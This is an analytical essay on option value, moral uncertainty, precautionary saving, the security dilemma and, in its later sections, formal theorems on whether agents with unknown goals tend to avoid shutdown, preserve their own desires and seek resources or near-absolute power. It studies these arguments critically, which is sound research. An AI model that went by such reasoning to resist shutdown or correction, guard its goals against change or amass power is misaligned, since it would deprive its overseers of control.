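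Acquiring more land would also give a changed self more to misuse. Suppose he could add an estate that would do 1 unit of good if he still had his ideals. If his changed self would enjoy it harmlessly, the estate is worth 0.7, and he should accept it if doing so means giving up less than that. If his changed self would use it to do 3 units of harm, it is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so he should refuse it even as a gift. If he already owned such an estate, he would have reason to dispose of it. Expecting to change for the worse therefore weakens the case for keeping options as well as for acquiring them, and it can make irreversibility a reason to choose an act.

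The option may also pass to other people. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good argue that we should avoid extinction for now, because our descendants can always choose to stop existing if things go badly. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in a dystopia are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to make that choice.

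Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and ending it is worth 0. If people would always end a bad future, continuing is worth 5. If they would end only one bad future in ten, continuing is worth 0.5. People in the good futures could choose wisely, but this doesn't add any value because they have no reason to end those futures.

### Wrong ways to gain options

Moral uncertainty also affects how an agent may acquire options. Suppose an agent will learn how much it likes each prize but may never learn whether lying is wrong. It could get a fourth prize, worth 0.05, by telling a lie. If it has 10 per cent credence in a moral view on which the lie is as bad as losing 1 unit of utility, the expected moral loss is 0.1, so it shouldn't lie. It has to count this loss even if it thinks the view is probably false. The lie would be worthwhile only if the agent's credence in that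 view were below 5 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to coercing people or taking what belongs to them. It doesn't count against learning a language or saving part of one's wages, so it is an objection to some ways of acquiring options, not to acquiring them in general. Preserving an option can involve the same wrongs, as when someone keeps a forest standing by threatening its owner.

The argument also assumes that the agent's credences lean against such acts. Credences spread over human moral views usually do, since many of those views condemn deception and few praise it for its own sake. But if an agent gave equal credence to a view that condemned the lie and one that praised it just as strongly, it would have no net moral reason to avoid lying.

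Refraining from an irreversible act usually looks safer. If a landowner leaves an old forest alone, she destroys nothing that might matter under any of the values she is considering, and she can still fell the trees later. Felling them now may be wrong on several views. Philosophers have used similar reasoning to defend vegetarianism. Moller wrote that "all of the risks fall on the one side", because avoiding meat doesn't seem to be wrong on any moral view.

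*Moral Uncertainty* argues that this is mistaken once we consider enough views. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and some of them, such as cows and sheep, appear to have moderately happy lives. On a view that counts bringing happy lives into existence as good, refusing to buy their meat may be wrong. A restricted diet can also cost money that would do good elsewhere. The book cites an estimate that about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country, and calculates that an extra $1.53 a week would add up to that over forty years.

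### When refraining does harm

The hardest test of the idea that refraining is safe is a case where someone will die unless the agent acts. *Moral Uncertainty* compares a view it calls Ordinary Morality, on which killing a person is 1,000 times as bad as letting one die, with a view on which the two are equally bad. The second view can be put on the same scale as the first in two ways. Either both are as bad as killing is under Ordinary Morality, or both are only as bad as letting someone die is under Ordinary Morality.

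| | Ordinary Morality | Equally bad, high stakes | Equally bad, low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Let one person die | −1 | −1,000 | −1 |

Suppose, using these numbers, that an agent must either kill one person or let five die, and that the badness of deaths adds up. If the agent divides its credence between Ordinary Morality and the high-stakes view, killing has the higher expected choice-worthiness once its credence in the high-stakes view exceeds about 20 per cent. If the alternative to Ordinary Morality is instead the low-stakes view, the agent should refrain from killing unless its credence in that view exceeds 99.6 per cent. The high-stakes and low-stakes views both hold that killing and letting die are equally bad, so the agent can't tell what to do from its credence in that claim alone.

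The agent could give some credence to both versions. If it gives them equal credence, it favours killing once its credence in each is above about 17 per cent, almost entirely because of the high-stakes version. According to the book, it is plausible "to some extent" that the high-stakes version will dominate in this way, but letting that version decide may be a kind of fanaticism if the agent's credence in it is very small.

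So an agent can't show that refraining is safe by counting the views that permit it. One view with high enough stakes can outweigh several others. When people will die either way, both choices are also irreversible. The agent may have better grounds for refraining where no one will be seriously harmed in the meantime, as with the forest.

A view on which letting people die is wrong can also favour acquiring resources. On that view, someone who could honestly earn enough to save a life would have a strong reason to earn it. But she would have to spend the money to save the life, so the view doesn't give her a reason to keep her options open.

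## Can keeping options require acquiring resources?

A person can gather resources just to keep the options she already has. A tenant saves money so that she can stay in her flat if she loses her job, and a farmer fills a water tank so that she will still have an orchard after a fire. Upkeep such as the nurse's annual fee protects a single option, but money and water have other uses, so the tenant and the farmer may end up with more options than they set out to protect.

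### Saving for a bad year

*Precautionary saving* is the extra saving that people do because their future income is uncertain. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, showed that it requires both a dislike of risk and convex *marginal utility*. A saver's marginal utility is the value to her of one more unit of spending, and it is convex if it falls steeply while she is poor and more gently as she gets richer. Kimball (1990) called this property prudence and measured its strength in the way that Gollier and colleagues later adopted.

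A freelance translator earns 70 this year. She values this year and next equally, earns no interest on savings, and gets utility ln x from spending x, so her marginal utility is 1/x. If she is certain to earn 70 next year as well, she saves nothing.

Now let next year's income be either 30 or 110, with equal chance. The average is still 70. But if she saves nothing, an extra unit next year will be worth 1/30 or 1/110 to her, which averages about 0.021, while a unit this year is worth only 1/70, or about 0.014. She should therefore move some money to next year. She does best by saving 10, which leaves her 60 to spend this year and either 40 or 120 next year, because a unit is then worth the same in both years:

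1/60 = ½ × (1/40 + 1/120)

A second translator's marginal utility falls in a straight line, 1 − x/200. She also dislikes risk, and would accept a lower average income to make it certain. But an extra unit is worth 0.85 to her in a bad year and 0.45 in a good one. The average is 0.65, the same as it would be with a certain income of 70, so she saves nothing.

Riskier income raises saving for anyone whose prudence is above zero. Gollier and colleagues found a stricter condition for better information to reduce early use of a suspect product. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 meets only the first condition, so she saves more if her income becomes riskier but less if she expects to learn more about her investments.

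The first translator's savings can both preserve an existing option and give her new ones. If her flat costs 35 a year, her savings of 10 let her stay there in a bad year, when she would otherwise have only 30. In a good year, the same 10 pays for things she couldn't have afforded before. She has to decide how much to save before she knows which kind of year it will be, so she can't save for one purpose without also saving for the other.

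An offer of insurance would help reveal her motive. Under one contract, she would pay 40 in a good year and receive 40 in a bad one, leaving her with 70 either way. She would accept the contract and stop saving. Someone saving to buy a house would still need to save after taking out the insurance.

### Saving when tastes are uncertain

The translator is unsure of her income but knows what she wants. In *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, Krishna and Sadowski (2014) instead study people whose tastes vary while they make a series of decisions about spending and saving. Each choice in this model also determines the next menu, whereas Kreps's agent chooses from a menu once.

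The simplest version, which Krishna and Sadowski set out in a 2012 draft, assumes that tastes in one period don't depend on tastes in the last. For someone who lives on her wealth w and earns no interest, it gives

V(w) = Σₛ p(s) · max [u(c, s) + δ · V(w − c)], with the maximum taken over spending c from 0 to w

where s is her taste this period, p(s) is its probability and δ is the weight she gives to the future. Each item on her menu is a pair: an amount to spend now and an amount to keep. Someone with 100 can choose any pair available to someone with 80, as long as she can throw money away, so a preference for flexibility makes more wealth at least as good as less. Saving means giving up spending today for a larger menu tomorrow.

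Krishna and Sadowski can also infer the probabilities of different tastes from a person's choices, which is impossible in Kreps's theory. A passing taste changes how much the person values spending now but not how much they value the wealth they keep, so the value of that wealth can be used as a fixed measure of each taste's strength.

Uncertain tastes can have the same effect as an uncertain income. Suppose the translator is certain to earn 70 in both years, but next year she is equally likely to need to spend 40 more than usual (perhaps to support a parent) or 40 less to be equally satisfied. The calculation is the same as before, and she saves 10.

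But uncertainty about tastes doesn't always increase saving. For example, someone might have 100 to spend over three years, value each year equally and earn no interest. Spending in the second year is equally likely to be worth nothing to her or twice as much as usual. She will find out which at the start of that year, before she divides what is left between the second and third years.

| Relative risk aversion | Saves in the first year if tastes are certain | Saves in the first year if tastes are uncertain |
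|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 64.9 |

She can spend her savings in whichever year they do more good, which gives her one reason to save more and one to save less, as better information did in Epstein's example. Krishna and Sadowski show that a person has a greater preference for flexibility when her beliefs about her future tastes are more spread out. So the saver in the bottom row has a greater preference for flexibility when her tastes are uncertain, but she accumulates less.

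Savings protect later choices only if the saver doesn't spend them on a temptation first. *Commitment Vs. Flexibility* models people who expect both to learn about their needs and to be tempted, and examines which spending and saving options they should have in each period. Such a person may want more wealth but less freedom to spend it, as when she pays into a pension she can't touch until she retires.

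### Protection that threatens other people

A government that builds an army only to keep what it has can still make other countries less secure, whereas the translator's savings don't make anyone else's flat less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Those states may then arm in response. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this as a spiral that can lead to competition, and even war, between states whose basic goals are compatible.

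Jervis gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The fleet's effect on other states didn't depend on what Britain intended.

States may also expand to protect what they have. According to Jervis, Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly because it needed to secure supplies for wartime. He argues that this motive would disappear if an international authority could guarantee access to supplies. Without that guarantee, a state may try to move borders it would prefer to leave alone.

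We can tell harmless protection from threatening protection by comparing what other people could do with and without it. Bars on a window leave everyone except burglars with the same options. When the United States agreed in 1922 not to fortify its Pacific islands, it refused to include Hawaii because defences there posed no threat to Japan. By contrast, the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states so that they wouldn't disturb their neighbours. He was seeking *influence*, the ability to affect what others do, and he would have protected Austria by taking choices away from the Italian states.

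The same resource can be harmless to others or leave them with less, depending on how someone gets or uses it. A farmer who collects rain from her own roof doesn't affect her neighbour's water supply. If she sinks a deeper well into an aquifer they share, she may dry up his, which gives him a reason to dig deeper too. Money is usually harmless to hold, but someone who uses it to buy the last grain in a famine takes food from others.

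### When to stop

Protection can justify acquiring another unit of a resource only while

(expected loss with k units) − (expected loss with k + 1 units) > c + r

where k is the number of units the agent already has, c is the price of the next one, and r is the cost of any reactions it provokes. The expected loss covers only the options the agent is trying to keep. This is the general rule for acquisition with protection as the only benefit, so if a unit fails this test, the agent needs some other reason to buy it.

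Suppose a farmer has a 40 per cent chance of losing an orchard worth 100 to fire. Each water tank costs 4 and halves the remaining chance of loss. The first tank reduces her expected loss by 20, the second by 10, the third by 5 and the fourth by 2.5, so she should buy three. If tanks cost 1 each, she should buy five.

Her expected loss without any tanks is 40, so no amount of protection can be worth more than that to her. Insurance lowers this limit. If a policy with a fixed premium would pay her 80 after a fire, she has only 20 left to protect. The first tank then reduces her expected loss by 4, which is no more than the tank costs. Her preparations also don't make fires more likely, so r is zero.

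The test sets a limit only if the list of options to protect stays the same. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India. "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India," Balfour said. Jervis notes that more power usually brings more commitments, and meeting them takes still more power.

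To illustrate Balfour's complaint with numbers, suppose a buffer territory prevents an expected loss of 8 to the homeland for as long as the state holds it. A second buffer in front of it would cut the chance of losing the first from 50 to 25 per cent, so it is worth at most 2 to the homeland. A third, which protects the second in the same way, is worth at most 0.5. If taking each buffer uses resources worth 1, the state should not take the third.

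But if the state comes to value each buffer at 8 in its own right, the next one is always worth 2 and always passes the test. The baseline is the state's current options, which now include everything it has already taken. The state can therefore expand without limit while describing each step as keeping what it has. To prevent this, it would have to keep using its original options as the baseline.

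### Rivals who respond

Now suppose the threat is a neighbour instead of a fire. Two farmers each own an orchard that the other might seize. A guard costs 4. Each guard a farmer hires lowers her expected loss by 6 and raises her neighbour's by 6. The table shows the effect on the first farmer of hiring one guard or none.

| | Neighbour hires none | Neighbour hires one |
|---|---|---|
| She hires none | 0 | −6 |
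| She hires one | 2 | −4 |

Each farmer does better with a guard, whatever the other does. If both hire one, the guards cancel out and each farmer is 4 worse off than if neither had hired one.

A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis quotes, used similar reasoning about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

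The farmers face the same choice about a second guard, and a third. If each orchard is worth 100 and each guard costs 4, each farmer will have spent the full value of an orchard by the time both have 25 guards. The next guard still reduces the expected loss by 6, so it is still worth buying. Every purchase is rational given what the other farmer has done, although each farmer eventually spends more than the orchard is worth. This kind of rivalry gives the strongest reason to think that an agent that wants only to keep its options may have to keep acquiring resources.

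The result changes if the neighbour hires a guard only in response to hers. His guard is then a consequence of her decision, so r is 6. Her guard would reduce her expected loss by 6 and cost her 10 in all, so she shouldn't hire one. Even if he would respond with only half a guard's worth of protection, r would be 3 and the total cost 7, which is still more than 6. According to Jervis, leaders who don't understand the security dilemma think that the only drawback of arms is the money spent on them, so they tend to buy too many.

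Rivals can hold back more easily if they let each other see what they are doing and move in small steps. Inspections give warning before a threat becomes serious. If rivals divide a large agreement into many small ones, each side loses little when the other cheats, and has more to lose by ending the arrangement.

A rivalry is also more likely to settle down if defending is easier than attacking. Jervis argues that when defence has the advantage, each side can restore its security by adding less than the other side just added. If one farmer adds ten guards and each farmer then responds to the other's latest increase with half as many, the neighbour adds five, the first farmer adds 2.5, and so on. They end up with about 13 and 7 extra guards. If each instead matches the other's increase in full, they keep taking turns adding ten guards indefinitely.

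Jervis expects expansion to stop or slow once a state's borders reach oceans or mountains, which favour defence. He argues that nuclear weapons have a similar effect, because a country that can retaliate after an attack doesn't need to match every weapon its rival builds. When he wrote, the United States was spending less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

The outcome also depends on how much the farmers trust each other. Suppose a guard lowers the farmer's expected loss by only 3 when her neighbour has no guard, because an unarmed neighbour is less of a threat. Hiring one would then leave her 1 worse off if he hires nobody, but still 2 better off if he hires one. She should hire a guard only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will. If each farmer thinks the chance that the other will hire a guard is lower than that, neither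 hires one.

States could misjudge each other in either direction. Jervis suggests that France's high demands for security in the 1920s may have created needless hostility. Britain made the opposite mistake with Hitler. It thought he had limited grievances that it could settle fairly, when he wanted far more than to keep what Germany had.

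## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Kreps's diner doesn't know what she will want. Suppose instead that she knows but the waiter doesn't. He can still try to predict her behaviour by working out what she would do given each taste she might have. People do the same when they ask how a machine that nobody has built yet would behave.

An agent's uncertainty about its own utilities is easy to confuse with an observer's uncertainty about them, because the arithmetic is the same. If an agent is unsure of its utilities for A, B and C, having all three options is worth 3/4 to it, and it would give up as much as 1/12 in utility to keep C. If the agent knows its utilities and an observer doesn't, the observer also calculates 3/4, but as an average over many possible agents. Two-thirds of these agents like A or B best and would give up nothing to keep C. The other third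 would give up 1/4 on average. The average over all the agents is still 1/12, although hardly any of them value C at that amount.

The two kinds of uncertainty therefore lead to different predictions when options have a price.

| Price | Agents with known utilities that would pay to keep C | Agents with known utilities that would pay to add D | What an agent unsure of its utilities would pay for |
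|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31% | 23% | keeping C and adding D |
| 0.06 | 28% | 20% | keeping C only |
| 0.20 | 17% | 10% | neither |

Fewer agents would pay to add a fourth prize than to keep a third, so the asymmetry between losing and gaining options remains. But most agents that know what they want wouldn't pay even 0.02 for either. Each wants its favourite prize and doesn't value flexibility for its own sake. An observer who doesn't know which prize each agent favours sees a tendency towards flexibility across the group.

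If keeping C is free, a third of the agents benefit from keeping it and the rest are indifferent. When agents must choose between menus that share no options, a majority strictly prefers the larger menu. For example, two-thirds of agents choose {B, C} over {A} because their favourite is B or C.

### Measuring power without knowing the goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of majority in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process* with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward. The agent wants as much reward as possible over time, but a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. An *optimal policy*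 is a rule for choosing actions that does as well as possible under a given reward function.

Their measure of power, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the agent's current state, and V(s) is the total discounted reward it would collect from there by acting optimally. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't affect the reward for being there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. Like Kreps's formula, this one averages the best result the agent could get under each possibility.

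Suppose each room's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in its room or move to a second room and stay there, the first room has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. If the second room always sends the agent straight back, the first room's POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1, because the agent can collect the second room's reward only every other step.

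### The fork

An agent at a fork can go left or right, and each path leads to two rooms. The agent can stay in either room on the right but in only one on the left, because the other left room always sends it back. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is optimal for most reward functions.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes left the better choice and swaps the rewards on the left with those on the right. Right then becomes the better choice, because the agent can do there whatever it could have done on the left, for the same reward. Every goal that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some goals that favour right have no partner that favours left.

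Here "most" means that, among all the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards to states, right is strictly better in at least as many as left is. This holds whatever the rewards are, so the observer doesn't need to know how likely each goal is. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, and the agent is very patient, right is better about 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem has several conditions:

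- Everything the agent could do after going left must have a counterpart on the right, once we relabel the states.
- To conclude that going right tends to give more power, the agent must be unable to return to the fork after going left.
- To conclude that going right tends to be optimal, the agent must be able to reach the rooms on each side only by choosing that side at the fork.
- For a strict majority, the right side must also offer something extra that would be the single best course under some goal.

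The condition about returning to the fork means that going left is irreversible. A related result is that the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99, if an agent can move between them in one step with certainty, in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A patient agent can therefore gain or lose much power only through moves that are slow, risky or impossible to undo. This fits the earlier point that, in a fixed and deterministic world, no act adds to the outcomes an agent can reach.

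Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetry that the fork requires. They prove a more widely applicable theorem for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to end up in the part of the environment that allows more long-run patterns of behaviour. Shutdown usually allows only one. If there are 99 other states where the agent could stay, and rewards are independent, shutdown is best for one goal in 100.

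The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost gets a single game-over screen, whereas a surviving player can still produce thousands of others. Most goals therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. The theorem concerns where agents finish, not how they get there, so a robot might well pause in the middle of a room but probably won't stay there for good.

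### Seeking power compared with what?

In this theory, one act is more power-seeking than another if it leaves the agent with at least as much expected POWER. The definition only compares acts with each other, and sets no baseline that an act must exceed. Suppose an agent's POWER is now 0.67, and its acts would leave it with 0.50, 0.67 or 0.75. Staying at 0.67 is more power-seeking than dropping to 0.50, and rising to 0.75 is more power-seeking than either. If every available act would reduce the agent's POWER, the agent would still be seeking power by choosing the act that reduced it least.

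Turner and colleagues deliberately count staying alive with a few options as seeking power compared with dying, and maximising one's options as seeking power compared with not doing so. The phrase "tends to seek power" therefore covers both an agent that avoids a dead end and one that tries to expand its options as far as it can.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that theorems of this type directly support only the milder behaviour of keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The objection is right about the applications to Pac-Man and to vases, where the agent only has to refrain from something. But the theorem would apply equally to gaining new options, for example if the right-hand path led to a workshop full of new tools, as long as the agent gave up no more by going right than by going left.

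### When more power is a detour

An act can lead to more power and still be the wrong choice for most goals. For example, a traveller wants to settle on one of three islands. One ferry goes to the first island, where she can stay or continue the next day to a harbour that serves the other two. Another ferry goes straight to the harbour. The first ferry lets her choose among all three islands and the second only two, but the second is quicker if she wants to settle on either of those two.

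If her tastes are random and she is patient, POWER is 3/4 after the first ferry and 2/3 after the second. But she should take the first ferry only if the first island is her favourite, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise she would waste a day keeping an option she already knows she won't use. Turner and colleagues obtain the same figures in an example showing that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power.

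A patient traveller who didn't yet know her own tastes, but would discover them in time, should take the ferry with three islands. She has a reason to make the detour because she is uncertain about her own goals. An observer's uncertainty about those goals would not give her a reason to do anything.

POWER also assumes that the agent knows how to get what it wants. Someone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but she doesn't have the power to win in any useful sense. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows. In their example, the agent can finish in any of three easy states or two hidden ones, which it can find only by picking the right action from an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can find the three easy states and to 5/6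 if it learns to find all five, so it gains power purely by learning. Before it knows about the hidden states, it will also prefer a path to two easy states over a path to one easy and two hidden states, even though the second path leads to more states.

### Agents that care what they do

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but describes the possibilities in more detail. The agent assigns a value to each possible world, meaning a complete way things might go, including the agent's own actions. It may therefore dislike gathering resources as much as it likes having them. The observer expects every world to have the same average value for the agent, considers a value above that average as likely as one the same amount below it, and learns nothing about the value of one world from the value of another.

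In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each as likely to lie above its average as below it, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. An observer couldn't predict whether such an agent would smash a vase, or whether it would buy a machine.

When there are three or more acts, and the values of worlds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes good worlds with bad ones, so its expected utility tends to be close to average and is seldom the highest. Suppose two acts each have a guaranteed result, and a third spreads its chances over so many worlds that its expected utility is always about average. The agent will choose the third only if both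 guaranteed results are below average, which happens a quarter of the time. This bias counts against some kinds of acquisition, such as an agent improving its own mind, because the agent may not be able to foresee what it will do afterwards.

### Take or wait

A different bias appears when one choice leads to another. In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait", the agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one.

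When there are ten prizes and the agent must take the last if it has turned down the other nine, it waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time. A *resolute* agent, which chooses the best overall plan and sticks to it, waits this often because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent, which predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that, takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the others.

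An agent can give up the option it has because it favours having more choices later. Here, the agent lets go of the first prize, the only option available on the first day, because waiting makes nine others reachable.

The bias towards waiting is weaker when waiting carries a penalty. Suppose the prizes have independent, uniform utilities and the agent loses a fixed amount of utility once, on the first day, if it waits. With a penalty of 0.1 it waits about 80 per cent of the time, and with a penalty of 0.5 only about 40 per cent. If there is only one later prize, it waits half the time with no penalty and about 40 per cent of the time with a penalty of 0.1. An observer who expects most agents to accept a penalty for later choices therefore has to show that there are enough later choices to outweigh it.

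The same mechanism makes an agent likely to preserve its current desires. Suppose it will later choose between two outcomes, and changing its desires would guarantee that it chose the first. Keeping its desires leaves two possible worlds open, while changing them leaves only one. If all three worlds are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

### Why this is not a bias towards survival

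Gallow then gives the agent a choice between an option that certainly keeps it alive and a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. The safe option ends the game. If the agent plays and survives, it faces the same choice again.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option or play Russian roulette for a chance at further choices. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with at least one round of roulette, including a plan to play five rounds and then stop, which gives the agent only a 40 per cent chance of survival. A resolute agent with random desires will therefore probably play, other things being equal. A sophisticated agent is less likely to play than a resolute one, but still more likely to play than not. Both are biased towards acts that could lead to more choices, even when those acts might lead to none. This differs from a bias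 towards resources, since an agent may have to spend resources to reach the next choice.

This conflicts less with the Pac-Man result than it might seem to, because staying alive in Pac-Man opens up far more possibilities than dying, while the safe option in the roulette game closes possibilities down. An observer who knows only that an act protects the agent's life can't tell which case applies.

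The disagreement about vases reflects a difference in how the two models represent desires. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so an agent can dislike where an act takes it but not the act itself. Gallow lets the agent care about both, which is more realistic, but his random desires oddly make the value of each world independent of every other. An agent that wants paperclips will like two worlds with the same number of paperclips about equally, even if it made them in different ways, and such agents are extremely rare in Gallow's model. Real goals probably lie somewhere between these models, with agents caring mostly about results and a little about how they get them.

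Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect this dislike than an equally strong liking, so he suggests that the observer could still expect a bias towards power. The observer could no longer be certain of it, because a strong enough dislike would outweigh any advantage of power.

### A larger set of lotteries

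In Tarsney's own framework, an agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Its decisions at the choice points determine a *lottery*, which gives each outcome a probability. The agent maximises expected utility. The observer has no reason to think the agent prefers one outcome to another, and rules out no pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

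Suppose a travel agency will send a woman to the beach, the mountains or the city, each with probability 1/3. If the beach came up, an exchange voucher would let her go to the mountains instead. She could still accept whatever came up, so the voucher gives her power in the sense of *inclusion*, meaning that the lotteries she can choose with it include the one she started with.

Suppose a traveller who can already go to the beach is offered a free voucher for the mountains. If her tastes are unknown, there is an even chance that she prefers the mountains and takes the voucher. Otherwise she has no use for it and is equally likely to take it or decline it. The probability that she takes it is therefore 75 per cent. Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this result to any agent with random goals, who is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the strictly larger set of lotteries.

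A more flexible voucher would let her move 10 percentage points of probability from any trip to any other. The old lottery now lies strictly inside the new set, so her possibilities expand in every direction. This is power as *interiority*. She can make whichever trip she likes best more likely. By Proposition 2, an agent will almost surely choose more power of this kind.

These agents will also run risks for power. Suppose that if she tries to get the flexible voucher and fails, she is left with her least favourite trip. Set her utility at 0 for that trip and 1 for her favourite. The voucher adds 0.1 to her expected utility, and she would accept at least a 13 per cent risk of failure to get it, however she feels about the remaining trip. Whether she would accept any risk for the exchange voucher depends on her tastes. If she likes the mountains best, the beach least and the city exactly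 halfway between, she would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. If she prefers the beach to the mountains, she would accept none. In general, an agent will run a small enough risk for power as interiority, but might not run even a small one for power as inclusion.

### What a price does to inclusion

Refraining from an irreversible act often passes the test of inclusion, at least roughly. An agent that spares a vase, for example, can usually break it later. Tarsney argues similarly that, with some idealisation, an agent that stays alive can do nothing and so bring about whatever would have followed its death.

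Acquiring an option usually fails the test because it means giving something up. If the flexible voucher costs £20, the woman can't buy it and still have both the original draw and the £20. Her new possibilities therefore don't include all the old ones, however useful the voucher is and however little she paid. Neither proposition then applies, and someone who cares about money but hardly at all about travel will refuse to buy the voucher.

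Whether the propositions support an action depends on what the agent must give up, not on whether it is keeping an option or gaining one. The nurse who pays to renew her registration gives up the possibility of having the money and no registration. Free information passes the test even though it is new, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney also suggests that money, energy and computing capacity can give power as interiority, although he regards this as a considerable idealisation. Even if he is right about having these resources, getting them usually takes something the agent could have used otherwise. The propositions therefore support keeping options more often than acquiring them, because keeping them less often requires giving something up.

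An agent may also give up almost nothing by acquiring resources if it takes them from something it doesn't care about. Thorstad describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources among the regions of a universe. The agent prefers to drain a region whose condition doesn't matter to it if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Suppose it cares about only one of ten regions, and draining each of the others would yield 5 units of resources but use up 2. It should drain all nine, for a net gain of 27. If draining each region used up 6 units, it should leave them alone. But this prediction requires the agent to be completely indifferent to those nine regions, and with desires like those in Gallow's model, the probability that an agent is exactly indifferent between two worlds is zero.

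### Powers that nobody can rank

Because inclusion rarely holds, Tarsney looks for a definition of power that compares more situations. He tries comparing sets of lotteries by size, after relabelling the outcomes so that it doesn't matter which ones the agent controls. For example, one act might lead to a free choice between outcomes 1 and 2, and another to an even gamble between outcomes 3 and 4. If the outcomes' utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, an agent takes the free choice about 71 per cent of the time. It takes the gamble if, for instance, it likes both 3 and 4 better than either 1 or 2.

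An agent with unknown goals isn't always more likely to choose the larger set of options. Suppose going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the lotteries available by going down include the one available by going up, plus another. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second to the first goes down. If those preferences are equally likely, going up and going down are equally likely too. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it.

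This is why Proposition 3 guarantees only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the larger relabelled set as the smaller one. Proposition 4 guarantees that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set if the relabelled smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one.

No definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose (Proposition 5). Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. It can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

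| Agent's goals | Expected utility if it rules one outcome out | Expected utility if it makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent, which dislikes only one outcome, wants protection from that outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the only outcome it likes. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say whether the protection or the better chance gives more power.

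The same difference affects the choice between keeping options and acquiring new ones. An agent content with most of what it could have now has more reason to guard against losing options, while one that finds almost everything disappointing has more reason to keep looking, like the agent in the earlier example that kept buying prizes because a few might have very large utilities.

### Near-absolute power

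*Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It gives the agent access to every lottery it could get any other way, so the difficulty of ranking situations disappears. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it can expect without it. Suppose all ten outcomes are equally likely unless the agent intervenes, and that a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent expects only 0.1 if it does nothing, so it should try for absolute power if the chance of failure is below 90 per cent. The easy-to-please agent expects 0.9 if it does nothing, so it should try only if the chance of failure is below 10 per cent.

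This is the strongest argument in the formal literature for predicting that agents with unknown goals will give something up to acquire new options. But it depends on how finely we describe outcomes. If "a quiet life without ever having sought power" counts as an outcome, an agent that seeks absolute power can no longer achieve that outcome. Tarsney accepts that absolute power may therefore be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough. He also expects the argument to have little predictive value in a world like ours, where seeking absolute power is dangerous and even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to it.

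### Goals that somebody chose

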